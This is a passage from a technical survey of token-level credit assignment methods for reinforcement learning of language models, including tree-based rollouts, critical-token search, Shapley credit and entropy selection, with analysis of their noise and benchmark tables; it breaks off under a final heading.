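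Every response in the tree provides both a value estimate and training data. Because responses share beginnings, the tree also requires generating fewer tokens. With SPO-tree's setting of 600 tokens for each of the first two segments, 216 responses of 2,048 tokens need about 208,000 generated tokens instead of 442,000.

### Noisy credit for long endings

Tree estimates are best for the first segments. In SPO-tree, each first segment's value is an average over 36 outcomes. For a first segment with only incidental content, at a success rate of 0.4, the variance of the credit is at most 0.03, compared with 0.05 for VinePPO with K = 9 and 0.24 for uniform credit.

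The last segments have only one outcome each. Their credit is the response's reward minus the average of six siblings, and at the same success rate this credit has a variance of 0.20, barely below that of uniform credit. SPO-tree's last segment contains everything after token 1,200, which is up to about 850 tokens with a context limit of 2,048 and 2,900 with a limit of 4,096. Every use of a verbal tic there gets the same noisy credit. The credit is zero only if all six siblings earn the same reward, as they do when the outcome is already decided.

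These noisy segments also dominate the training data. SPO-tree's objective counts each segment once, and 216 of the 258 segments in a full tree are last segments. Kazemnejad and colleagues kept auxiliary rollouts out of VinePPO's training data partly to avoid a similar skew towards late positions. An incidental token's average push is still zero, but useful decisions late in a response get much more weight than early ones. SPO-tree drops segments with zero credit, which reduces the imbalance.

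*TreeRPO* scales credit by dividing by μ(1 − μ), where μ is the group's mean value, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Yang and colleagues object to GRPO's scaling because it gives the values 0, 0, 1, 1 and the values 0.49, 0.49, 0.51, 0.51 the same credits of ±1. In a tree, siblings that differ only in phrasing would often produce the second pattern. Dividing by μ(1 − μ) gives ±2 for the first pattern and ±0.04 for the second, so small accidental differences stay small. Yang and colleagues say this keeps GRPO's scaling for 0-or-1 rewards, but μ(1 − μ) is the variance of such rewards and GRPO divides by its square root. With TreeRPO's formula, a success gets a credit of 1/μ. If one of eight last segments succeeds, all of its tokens, including filler, get +8, compared with +2.6 under GRPO's formula.

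### What the tree methods gained

Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already wrote long reasoning, on MATH with a context limit of 2,048 tokens, later raised to 4,096. They then tested it on 500 MATH problems under different limits. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Context limit at test time | Starting model | GRPO | SPO-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
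| 2K | 56.6 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
| 4K | 74.0 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| 32K | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

SPO-tree's lead over GRPO is large when the token limit is tight and nearly vanishes when it isn't. SPO-tree seems to have taught the model to use fewer tokens to reach answers it could already find. Guo and colleagues read this as a sign of more precise credit, and training that had stopped reinforcing filler would produce this pattern. But SPO-tree used the mask here and the GRPO baseline did not. On GSM8K the mask alone raised GRPO's score by 7.9 points, so we can't tell from the table how much of the lead comes from the tree.

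*TreeRPO* reports an average lead of 2.9 points over GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks, ranging from 2.4 to 3.5 points, with responses 18.1% shorter. These results come from one 1.5-billion-parameter model after 360 training steps. GRPO sampled eight responses per question, at most 9,200 tokens in total, while a full tree can take up to 224,000. Real trees are smaller because some branches finish early, but TreeRPO could still use much more computation than GRPO over the same number of steps.

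*CATPO* (2026) points out that a tree whose responses are all right or all wrong gives no gradient, so the computation used to sample it is wasted. *TRACE* (2026) keeps *TreeRPO*'s update and changes only the choice of where to branch, to put samples where they are more useful.

### Trees hidden in ordinary responses

A group of GRPO responses forms a tree if some of them begin with the same words. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (Tran, Yao and Yu, 2025) uses this tree without generating any more text. Its Prefix-to-Tree procedure merges identical beginnings and estimates the value of each as the average reward of the responses that start with it, and its training algorithm, TEMPO, uses these values. The version published at ACL, *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Yao and Yu, 2026), keeps both names.

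TEMPO gives token t of response i the advantage

Âᵢ,ₜ = [ (rᵢ − mean of the group) + V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ) ] / (standard deviation of the group)

The first bracketed term is GRPO's uniform credit. The value difference is zero except at tokens where the responses split. Suppose the nine responses in the small tree were ordinary samples that happened to share those beginnings. Before the division, every token of a correct response that starts with A gets +0.56, including filler. The token at which A splits from B and C gets another 0.56, for a total of 1.11. The sibling method gave zero credit to everything after A, but TEMPO still reinforces all of it.

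TEMPO therefore can't reduce the credit that incidental content receives, and at some tokens it adds more. Independently sampled responses usually diverge early, and even a choice as minor as "Okay" or "Let's see" separates them permanently. If only one response opens with "Okay", its value after that word is its own reward, so the word gets uniform credit twice. The extra credit also averages to zero over many responses, but the noise on that word doubles.

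The splits are also few, since six responses can split at most five times, however long they are. Each split occurs between responses that have been identical up to that point. Tran and colleagues show that the most common splitting tokens in mathematics include "let", "find", "solve" and "suppose", and interpret these as the points where the model chooses a plan. Some probably are, but these words also typically begin a solution, which is where any group of samples first diverges.

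The reported gains are nevertheless solid. With six responses per prompt, TEMPO beat GRPO on MATH by 4.6 points with Qwen3-1.7B and by 3.4 with Qwen3-4B, and it led on all six mathematical and medical benchmarks with both models. It reached GRPO's best accuracy 1.4 times faster on MATH and 1.6 times faster on MedQA, a medical question set. In a separate experiment with the smaller model on MATH, TEMPO led by only 0.5 to 2 points for groups of three to nine responses, which is hard to reconcile with the 4.6-point gain. Extra weight on the early tokens where responses diverge could help a model learn to choose between approaches without improving its phrasing.

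### Shapley values

The differences between successive values depend on the order of the steps. If a step states the key idea and a later one repeats it, the first gets all the credit. An alternative is the Shapley value, from a 1953 paper by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley on dividing the winnings of a team. To credit a step, one imagines adding the steps in every possible order, records how much the chance of success changes when the step joins, and averages:

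φᵢ = average over all orders of [ v(earlier steps and i) − v(earlier steps) ]

Here v(S) is the chance of success given only the steps in S. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026), which applies Shapley values to reinforcement learning more generally, lists their defining properties: the credits sum to the total effect, interchangeable contributors get equal credit, and a contributor that never changes the result gets zero.

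The last property is useful for incidental content. *SSVPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies it to mathematical reasoning. The method rearranges the steps of a response into alternative chains, measures each step's marginal contribution, and uses the steps with zero credit to shorten the reasoning. This goes further than assigning a zero advantage, which leaves a habit of writing filler unchanged.

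The exact calculation needs too many rollouts for long responses. Five steps have only 32 subsets, but 20 steps have more than a million, and nine rollouts for each would mean over nine million rollouts for one response. Any practical version must sample or restrict the combinations, and sampling makes a useless step's credit noisy again instead of exactly zero.

A deeper problem is that Shapley credit and the advantage measure different things. Suppose a response states the key idea and then restates it in other words, and either statement alone would raise the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.9. Each statement comes first in half of the orders and gets +0.5 only in those, so each gets +0.25 on average. The true advantage of the restatement is zero, because the response already contained the idea. Weighting the update directly by Shapley values would therefore reinforce repetition. The chains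 also include texts that the model would rarely write, such as a final calculation without the equation it depends on. The chance of success from such a text is a poor guide to the model's normal behaviour.

Li and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 11.6%, 18.1% lower token use and 1.6 times better reasoning efficiency. These figures are relative to "vanilla methods", so they are a poor guide to the method's lead over VinePPO or SPO, though Li and colleagues say it beat both across seven benchmarks. The shorter responses suggest that repetition did not come to dominate the model's output during training. *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization* (Nath, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method for models trained on search and recommendation tasks.

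### One tested segment per group

An agent's rollouts take a lot of time and compute because each one has to restore the environment and act in it. In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) therefore test a single segment of a single response. Their method, PROVER, starts from an ordinary GRPO group of eight attempts at a task and continues only if one, two or three succeeded.

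A separate language model, the judge, then reads one successful attempt and searches the failed ones for the difficulties they ran into. It proposes a segment of at most four turns that may explain the difference. The judge gives no score. PROVER restores the situation just before the segment and just after it, and the model being trained makes K = 8 fresh attempts from each point. The difference between the two success rates, Δ̂, estimates the segment's advantage. Every token that the model wrote in the segment then gets

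Â = A_GRPO + λ · max(Δ̂, 0)

with λ = 1. All other tokens keep their GRPO credit, and the 16 extra attempts don't enter the training data.

Jung and colleagues say that Δ̂ is an unbiased estimate of the segment's advantage. That is true of the difference itself, but the bonus is biased upward because the rule keeps positive differences and discards negative ones. For a segment that changes nothing, at a success rate of 0.4, two sets of eight attempts give a positive difference about 40% of the time, and the average bonus is about 0.10 when it should be zero. A harmful segment in a successful attempt is never penalized and receives only the same positive uniform credit as the rest.

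An inflated bonus favours one phrase over another only when the judge's choice of segments depends on how they look. If the judge is equally likely to propose a segment whichever phrase the model used, the bonus acts like a baseline and contributes nothing on average. But suppose a segment opens with "Now I see the problem" half of the time, the phrase has no effect on success, and the judge proposes the segment 30% of the time with the phrase and 10% of the time without it. The phrase then earns an average bonus of 0.03 and its absence 0.01, so each successful attempt that PROVER examines raises the phrase's log-odds by an average of 0.005. A two-sided rule would remove this push, because the average bonus for a useless segment would be zero however the judge chose. The one-sided rule therefore lets some of the judge's preferences into the reward, even though the judge never assigns a number.

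The bonus is small next to the uniform credit that PROVER leaves in place. In an eligible group, every token in a successful attempt, including the incidental ones, still gets a uniform credit between 0.63 and 0.88. Filler tokens inside the chosen segment also get the bonus.

Jung and colleagues trained agents to do household tasks in a text simulator, shop online and answer questions that require searching. The table gives average scores across all three, in percent, for two sizes of Qwen3.5.

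| Method | 2B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with the same number of extra attempts | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| SPO-tree | 42.4 | 60.4 |
| SPO-chain | 50.5 | 60.6 |
| CriticSearch (a language model scores each action) | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| PROVER | 59.4 | 64.4 |

The second row rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that any extra attempts would have helped as much. SPO did no better than GRPO on the larger model and clearly worse on the smaller one, so its gains in mathematics did not carry over to these agents, at least in Jung and colleagues' implementation. The spread they report comes from three evaluation runs, so it gives little indication of how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

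PROVER's gain depends on the judge finding good segments. When Jung and colleagues chose segments at random instead of using the judge on the larger model, the average score was 59.7, about the same as GRPO's. On the search task, the estimated effect was positive for 19.5% of random segments and for 58.5% to 72.4% of the segments that four different judges proposed. Noise alone can't produce the higher figures, since a segment with no effect gives a positive estimate less than half the time. Many of the judges' segments must therefore have raised the chance of success. The most capable judge did not produce the best agent on any of the three tasks, which is consistent with a design in which the judge only proposes segments.

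## Finding critical tokens by replacing them

PROVER tests a segment that a judge has proposed, while other researchers test single tokens. They cut a response off at a token, replace that token, sample many continuations, and compare the success rate with that of continuations that keep the original token. If the choice of token doesn't affect the outcome, the two rates differ only by sampling noise.

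### One token against another

In state sₜ, write a for the original token and a′ for its replacement. The estimate is a difference of two averages:

Δ̂(a, a′) = (1/K) Σₖ R(sₜ, a, cₖ) − (1/K) Σₖ R(sₜ, a′, c′ₖ)

Here cₖ and c′ₖ are continuations that the current model samples after each token, and R is the outcome reward of the completed response. The replacement is normally the best alternative, in practice a token with high probability under the model.

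The advantage instead compares the token with the model's average choice, which includes the token itself. If the model picks a with probability p and a′ otherwise, the formula behind SPO's cut points gives A = (1 − p) · Δ, where Δ is the true difference between the two success rates.

The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose the model multiplies 7 by 8 and writes 56 with probability 0.99 and 54 otherwise. Its chance of success is 0.9 after 56 and 0.1 after 54. The replacement test gives 56 a score of 0.8, but its advantage is only 0.008. The answer depends heavily on that token, but the model already writes it almost every time, so reinforcing it further would help little.

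Both measures are zero for an incidental token, so either can identify phrasing that doesn't deserve credit. They have different effects when used as weights in a policy gradient update. With two possible tokens, using Δ instead of A doubles the expected update without changing its direction. With more than two, the direction can also change, because Δ compares the token with only one alternative.

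### The token after which a response is lost

Lin, Liang and colleagues introduced the idea of critical tokens in mathematical reasoning in *Critical Tokens Matter* (2024). They took wrong responses and sampled 64 continuations after every token. The critical token is the first one after which all 64 fail, as long as fewer than 5% succeed after each later token. In their main example, the model writes that someone "owed" money, and every continuation fails. Replacing "owed" with a word such as "paid" makes a correct answer much more likely.

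The rule found a critical token in all 100 wrong responses that Llama-3-8B wrote for MATH problems, and in 99 of 100 for GSM8K. It would find one in almost any wrong response, though Lin and colleagues take these results as proof that critical tokens exist. A finished wrong response has no chance of success, so some token must be the first at which the chance reaches zero. If the chance had already fallen gradually before that point, that token would not be especially important.

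The replacement experiment is better evidence. Lin and colleagues barred the model from writing the critical token, let it choose another, and sampled continuations. About 30% of single attempts then succeeded, so the model had often lost a substantial chance of success by writing that one token. They also report that more than 90% of the problems had at least one success in 64 attempts, but this doesn't require a high success rate, because a 5% chance per attempt would produce at least one success 96% of the time.

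*Finding the Cracks* (2026) used paraphrases to find candidate critical tokens in the early steps of 100 wrong responses. Replacing these candidates improved accuracy significantly more than replacing random tokens.

The critical token differed from the token that human annotators marked as the error in 65% of the GSM8K responses and 87% of the MATH responses. On MATH, the critical token came before the marked error in 56 cases and after it in 31. A response can be headed for a wrong answer before it contains a false statement, if the model has committed to an approach it can't carry out. It can also reach the right answer after a false statement, if the model corrects it.

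Sampling after every token was too expensive for a training set, at an average of 581,425 extra tokens per GSM8K response and 7.6 million per MATH response. Lin and colleagues therefore replaced it with an approximation. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on correct responses and another on wrong ones, and scored each token of a wrong response by

log s = (1 + β) log P⁺ − β log P⁻ − log Z

where P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities that the two copies give the token, β is 1, and Z makes the scores sum to 1 over the vocabulary. A low score means that the token is typical of wrong responses but not of correct ones.

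cDPO uses the scores in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make the better of two responses more likely relative to the worse. It multiplies each token's contribution in the wrong response by 1 − s. Averaged over three models, cDPO reached 77.2% on GSM8K, against 75.4% for the best competing method and 71.3% for the better of two ordinary DPO runs. On 500 MATH problems, it scored 33.4%, against 32.3% for the best competitor.

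The scores do not cleanly separate critical tokens from incidental ones. If both copies open with "Okay" half the time, the formula scores that word 0.5, so it receives half the full penalty, while a near-certain token receives almost none. cDPO does not apply the scores to the correct response in each pair, so every token there counts equally.

### Training pairs one token long

A month after Lin and colleagues' paper, Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) described pivotal token search, a way to train on the decisive token alone. The search estimates the chance of success at the start and end of a response by sampling continuations. If the two estimates differ by more than a threshold, it cuts the response in half and repeats this on each half. It stops splitting a piece when the piece changes the chance by less than the threshold or is a single token, and it keeps the single tokens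 that cause a large change.

The search can miss pivotal tokens. According to the report, it finds all of them only if the chance of success nearly always moves in the same direction. In the report's example, GPT-4o attempts a MATH problem that it solves 31% of the time. It writes "negative", although "product" was more likely, and the chance of success jumps. Soon afterwards it writes "(a" where it would usually have written "(b", and the chance falls again. If a piece of text contained both tokens and the two changes cancelled out, the search would stop there and find neither.

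The illustration is also a good argument against uniform credit. Training with DPO on this response as a correct example would strongly raise the probability of "(a", because it was an unlikely choice, even though it made success less likely.

Microsoft turned each pivotal token into a DPO pair. The prompt is the original question plus the text up to that point, the accepted response is a single token that raises the chance of success, and the rejected response is a single token that lowers it. The training pair therefore compares two specific tokens, whereas the search compares each token with the model's average choice. Nothing else in the response enters the loss, so filler tokens aren't trained directly. Microsoft searched only questions that the model solved between 20% and 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare on very easy and very hard ones. The final training set had about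 250,000 examples, more than half of them multiple-choice questions.

Many of the pivotal tokens were not mistakes. In one example, the model could multiply both sides of an equation by each denominator separately or cross-multiply directly. Both methods are valid, but the model was more reliable with the second. A process reward model trained to label steps as correct or incorrect would label both correct.

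The table compares versions of Phi-4 after ordinary fine-tuning and after two kinds of preference training. In the second kind, GPT-4o ranked whole responses. HumanEval is a programming benchmark, and ArenaHard uses a GPT-4 judge to grade chat responses. Scores are in percent.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning only | With pivotal-token pairs | With judge-ranked pairs | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
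| MATH | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| HumanEval | 79.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| ArenaHard | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |

On MATH, pivotal-token pairs added 3.4 points and judge-ranked pairs added 0.5. But the two datasets differ in their questions, their size and how Microsoft decided which response was better. The report doesn't include a comparison with DPO on whole responses to the same questions, with the same answer checks, which would isolate the value of single-token pairs.

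### Replacing every token in parallel

Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, reduced the test's computation enough to apply it to every token of thousands of responses. They started from problems that the model solved with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. For each token of a correct response, they substituted the model's second and third choices in turn and let the model finish greedily. They called the token critical if both attempts gave a wrong answer.

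The rule uses one continuation per alternative, with no averaging. Since the replaced tokens are known in advance, the continuations for all positions can run in parallel. For Qwen2.5-7B, this cut the time to annotate 1,000 responses on eight GPUs from 13.29 hours to half an hour.

Ruan and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on its own correct GSM8K responses, but only on the critical tokens. The table shows average accuracy over eleven mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

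| Model | Share of tokens critical | Fine-tuned on all tokens | Fine-tuned on critical tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5 | 49.3 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.7 | 61.1 | 63.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 9.8 | 38.7 | 39.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | 11.6 | 39.7 | 42.3 |

The gains are large for the Qwen2.5 models and negligible for Llama. Selecting the same number of tokens by the model's uncertainty helped Qwen2.5-7B less, with an average of 55.4%. When the team then trained the fine-tuned models with GRPO, those fine-tuned only on critical tokens kept more varied outputs and finished with higher accuracy on GSM8K and MATH.

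Numbers made up over 80% of critical tokens for Qwen2.5-7B and over half for Llama. A replacement test should produce this result, since changing a digit in a correct calculation usually ruins it. Qwen2.5-7B gave its critical tokens an average probability of 0.905, almost the same as the 0.904 it gave the rest. Most critical tokens therefore resemble the 56 in the earlier example, with a large replacement effect and a small advantage. The rule finds tokens the answer depends on, but the model doesn't necessarily need to improve at those tokens.

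The rule is much better at leaving out phrasing. Words made up about 9% of the critical tokens for Qwen2.5-7B but more than 45% of the others, so the rule marked fewer than 2% of all words as critical. For Llama, it marked at most about 6%. Fine-tuning on correct responses normally reinforces every word in them, and this method removes nearly all of that reinforcement.

The rule will still mark some words by chance. Suppose a word has no effect and the model succeeds 80% of the time whatever it writes there. If the two outcomes are independent, both replacements fail 4% of the time. A looser rule, which requires at least one of them to fail, would mark the word 36% of the time. This may be why the looser rule gave a lower average accuracy in Ruan and colleagues' tests, 57.2% against 59.2%. When the rule marks a word that has no effect, training reinforces the word the model wrote and never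 the alternative, so these errors would slowly entrench the model's favourite phrasing. Pivotal-token pairs have less of this problem, because noise should favour either of two equivalent words about equally often.

### Which sentences matter

Interpretability researchers, who study how models produce their outputs, apply the same test to whole sentences. They mostly want to understand reasoning rather than train models on it, but their measurements show which kinds of content deserve credit.

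In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, which writes long reasoning before it answers. They chose ten hard MATH problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect response to each. The responses averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they sampled 100 continuations from just before it and 100 from just after it, and measured how much the distribution of final answers differed between the two sets.

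When the model would have written much the same sentence anyway, most continuations that start before the sentence contain a version of it, so the measured difference is small even if the sentence is important. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only the continuations whose next sentence had a different meaning, judged by a measure of text similarity. Like the replacement test for tokens, the filtered test compares a sentence with its alternatives instead of with the model's average choice.

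Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or reconsidered earlier steps had the largest effects. Calculations and recalled facts had smaller effects, although they made up about half of all sentences. An older test, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer at once, gave the opposite ranking, with calculations at the top. Bogdan and colleagues explain that a calculation may be necessary for the answer yet follow almost inevitably from an earlier plan. Forcing an early answer therefore credits the calculation, while resampling credits the plan.

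In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It works towards an answer of 20, which wrongly counts a leading zero, and its chance of success falls over several sentences. In the thirteenth sentence it decides to convert the number to decimal first. Its chance of success jumps, and it eventually reaches the correct answer of 19. The forced-answer test misses this sentence because the model has not yet calculated anything at that point.

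Bogdan and colleagues studied only twenty responses from one model, and they call the work preliminary. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. Three Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, each wrote 1,800 responses to 180 mathematics problems, and the researchers sampled 50 continuations at every step. They measured each step's advantage, but they counted a continuation as a success if it reached the same final answer as the original response, even if that answer was wrong.

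At a success rate of 0.5, the difference between two averages of 50 samples each has a standard deviation of 0.1, so testing hundreds of steps one by one would flag many that have no effect. Du and colleagues instead looked for points where the chance of success settled at a new level, and called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it had changed that chance by more than 0.1.

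Consequential steps were relatively rare, and rarer still when the smallest model ran in its long-reasoning mode. In correct responses without that mode, steps that expressed doubt or checked earlier work were the most likely to be consequential. In long-reasoning mode, doubt again ranked high, but so did calculation, which *Thought Anchors* had found less important. The two studies used different models, problems and measures, so it is hard to say why their results for calculation differ. Doubt ranked high in both, which suggests that words like "wait" often affect the rest of the response.

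But in one response, Du and colleagues found two steps that began "Alternatively, maybe" and suggested that the model had made an error. One had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, while the other uncovered a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%. Language models that tried to identify the consequential steps from the text did better than a simple baseline but fell far short of the accuracy that the measurement noise would allow. Fine-tuning a model for the task helped a good deal on incorrect responses but much less on correct ones. This casts doubt on any method that decides from the text alone which parts of a successful response deserve credit, and it supports testing the judge's proposals with rollouts, as PROVER does.

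In *Thought Branches*, Macar (2025) found that inserting text the model hadn't written had small and unstable effects in decision-making tasks, compared with resampling until the model produced the desired content by itself. A replacement test is therefore safest when the alternative is a token the model might have written. *Thought Branches* also measures how often a removed idea comes back later in the response. If the model nearly always returns to an idea, each statement of it has a small advantage and should get little credit in training.

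### When repeating the test changes the result

Every test described so far returns the model to an earlier point by feeding it the text up to that point, but this doesn't restore quite the same internal state. While writing, the model processes one token at a time and stores the intermediate results. When it rereads the text, it processes many tokens together, alongside other requests. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one the model writes, and everything after it.

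Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured how this affects credit estimates, using GSM8K problems and three models of about 4 to 7 billion parameters. The models wrote eight responses per problem, and Matteson selected tokens where the top choice was less than 2.7 times as likely as the runner-up. He then computed the difference between each original token and its best alternative, usually from four continuations of each.

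He did this three times with the same random seeds. In the first pass, the model resumed from the stored results of the original response. The second pass repeated the first exactly, to show how much estimates vary when nothing is deliberately changed. In the third, he cleared the stored results and fed the text back in, as researchers normally do. The table shows how often the sign of the estimate (positive, zero or negative) differed from the first pass, among tokens where at least one pass gave a non-zero estimate.

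| Setting | Text fed back in (%) | Exact repeat (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, K = 4 | 33.8 | 15.1 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, K = 8 | 35.7 | 10.4 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, K = 16 | 36.8 | 23.0 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one greedy continuation | 40.2 | 13.8 | 26.5 |
| GRPO-trained 7B model, K = 4 | 35.4 | 9.1 | 26.3 |
| Phi-4-mini, K = 4 | 48.6 | 20.8 | 27.8 |

An exact repeat of the first pass gave a different sign on 9% to 23% of tokens. Feeding the text back in changed the sign 14 to 28 percentage points more often. The greedy setting is the closest to Ruan and colleagues' rule, but most of their critical tokens were not borderline, so the sign probably changes less often for them.

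Few of these changes switched an estimate between positive and negative. With four continuations of each token, estimates move in steps of 0.25, so one different outcome can turn a zero into a small positive or negative number. The errors also showed no clear direction. In the main setting, feeding the text back in shifted estimates by −0.011 on average (95% confidence interval −0.029 to +0.006).

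This matters much less for methods that average than for methods that select. VinePPO adds up small credits over many tokens and responses, so errors without a consistent direction largely cancel. In a method that trains only on tokens above a threshold, a slight change in an estimate can determine whether a token is included. Matteson selected the tokens with an estimated effect of at least 0.5 and compared the sets from different passes using the Jaccard index, the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either. The index ranged across settings from 0.34 to 0.90 between the first pass and the re-fed pass, and from 0.63 to 0.96 between the two exact passes. For two sets of 100 tokens, an index of 0.34 means they share about 51.

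Matteson also tested batch-invariant kernels, a remedy other researchers had developed. These versions of the basic numerical routines always add numbers in the same order, however the computer groups the work. With them, all three passes gave identical estimates at all 395 tokens he tested, which is strong evidence that rounding caused the differences. The kernels make the computation somewhat slower.

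The study is small, with a single author and less than $10 of computing, and it uses only GSM8K and one version of one inference program. Matteson didn't compare two re-fed passes with each other, so it is unclear how much re-fed estimates vary. Rereading the text also changes how requests are grouped, and he didn't run the requests one at a time to separate the two effects. He discloses a conflict of interest, since he develops a tool for saving and restoring a model's state, but he recommends the batch-invariant routines ahead of it.

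Identical estimates can still be wrong, because all three passes used the same random seeds and the comparison therefore leaves out most of the ordinary sampling noise. That noise is a bigger problem at small K. Suppose a token has no effect and the chance of success is 0.5 either way. With four continuations of each option, the estimated effect reaches 0.5 in either direction 29% of the time. With 16 continuations, this happens less than 1% of the time. A developer who selects tokens with K = 4 would therefore pick many incidental ones, and batch-invariant kernels would only ensure that the same ones were picked each time.

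## Credit signals computed without extra rollouts

Every training batch already contains several scored responses to each prompt, along with the probability the model gave each token. Many researchers try to estimate token-level credit from this data, either directly or by running the model over the finished responses a few more times.

### What successful responses reveal about a token

Bayes' rule links a token's effect on the chance of success to how often it turns up in successful responses:

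V(sₜ₊₁) = V(sₜ) · P(aₜ | sₜ, success) / π(aₜ | sₜ)

The numerator is the token's probability among the continuations that succeed, and the denominator is its probability among all continuations. If the two are equal, the ratio is 1, so the token leaves the value unchanged and earns no credit.

In the five-step example, suppose the model attempts the prompt 100 times. It finds the key idea in 20 attempts, 18 of which succeed, and 22 of the other 80 attempts succeed. The key idea therefore appears in 20% of all attempts but in 18 of the 40 successful ones, or 45%. The ratio is 45/20 = 2.25, and multiplying the starting value of 0.4 by 2.25 gives 0.9, the value after the key idea. The opening "Okay" appears in 50 of the 100 attempts and in 20 of the 40 successful ones, so its ratio is 1.

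*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) developed this idea for reinforcement learning in general. It multiplies the outcome by the factor 1 − π/h, where h is the action's probability once the outcome is known. The factor is zero if other actions would have led to the same outcome.

The identity is exact, but h is not observable. Estimating it by counting would require many continuations from the same state, which are themselves auxiliary rollouts. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) discusses the practical difficulty of estimating the ratio, which also arises in other kinds of reinforcement learning. The methods below replace the ratio with something easier to compute, and they differ in how closely they approximate it.

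### Tokens where the model was unsure

The simplest replacement is entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are:

H(s) = −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token. A near-certain token has almost the same probability among successes as overall, so its credit is close to zero. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) treats token credit as the shift in next-token probabilities after conditioning on the outcome, and calls it "entropy-bounded". Low entropy therefore rules out a large expected credit, but high entropy doesn't imply one. An even choice between "Okay" and "Let's see" has an entropy of 0.69 nats, the highest possible for two options. If finding the key idea were a single two-way choice with a 20% probability, its entropy would be 0.50 nats, so ranking by entropy would put the incidental phrase above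 the key idea.

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) nevertheless reports that entropy is a good guide to which tokens to train on. Its modified version of DAPO keeps only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in the policy gradient loss, which requires no extra passes. Accuracy held steady or rose on six benchmarks, and responses grew longer at every model size. The paper concludes that the high-entropy minority drives learning. Another reading is that the probabilities of near-certain tokens hardly change under any update, so dropping those tokens makes little difference. The remaining tokens still get uniform credit, including free choices of wording, where the noise was already largest.

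Entropy selection has one advantage over the mask in Guo and colleagues' segment method, which selects each token by its own probability. Entropy depends on the state and not on which token is sampled, so the rule keeps or drops "thus" and "hence" together, and the updates to them still cancel on average. The mask can keep the rare word and drop the common one, which leaves a systematic bias in the updates.

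Later results are less favourable to entropy selection. In *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and measured its average accuracy over eight benchmarks. Training only on high-entropy tokens gave 28.7%, compared with 28.6% for ordinary GRPO.

Entropy may also mean different things in correct and wrong responses. *ACPO* (2026) pairs correct and wrong responses to the same competition problems and marks the first error. Entropy is similar in both before that point, then rises in the wrong response. Penalizing high-entropy tokens in failed responses would therefore penalize the tokens after the error instead of the error itself. *ACPO* instead emphasizes uncertain tokens in successful responses and confident ones in failed responses. This correction is sensible, but a confident token in a failed response may also be correct arithmetic.

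### When a few tokens take all the weight

Another problem appears when researchers turn such signals into weights that sum to 1 over a response. *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) compared several weightings in runs that used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the model and training small added matrices. In the table, the effective share of tokens is 1/(T Σ wₜ²), where T is the number of tokens and wₜ is a token's weight. It is 100% for uniform weights and falls towards zero as the weight concentrates on a few tokens. Accuracy is measured on 200 held-out MATH problems, and "solved in four" means that at least one of four sampled attempts was correct.

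| Weighting | Effective share of tokens (%) | Accuracy (%) | Solved in four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100 | 62.0 | 67.5 |
| Surprisal, −log π(a) | 5.2 | 52.0 | 65.0 |
| Drop in entropy after the token | 7.3 | 60.0 | 70.0 |
| Change in probability since training began | 5.5 | 56.5 | 67.0 |
| ARCA | 33.4 | 59.0 | 68.0 |

ARCA weights each token by how far the added matrices move the model's internal representation at that position. This keeps the weights from concentrating on a few tokens, but it measures how much training has changed the model at each position, not whether the token helped earn the reward.

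Lafuente-Mercado blames LoRA, arguing that it keeps the model so close to its starting point that signals based on output probabilities no longer carry information about what training has changed. This would make the weights either nearly uniform or extremely sparse, so almost any extreme result would fit the explanation. The experiment doesn't include full fine-tuning for comparison, and surprisal would probably be sparse there too, because most tokens in a response are nearly certain and have almost no surprisal. With one model, one random seed and 200 test problems, most of the accuracy differences are within noise. The result is still a useful warning, since uniform credit had the best single-attempt accuracy and the three probability signals gave nearly all the credit to about one token in fifteen.

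### Unlikely tokens in correct responses

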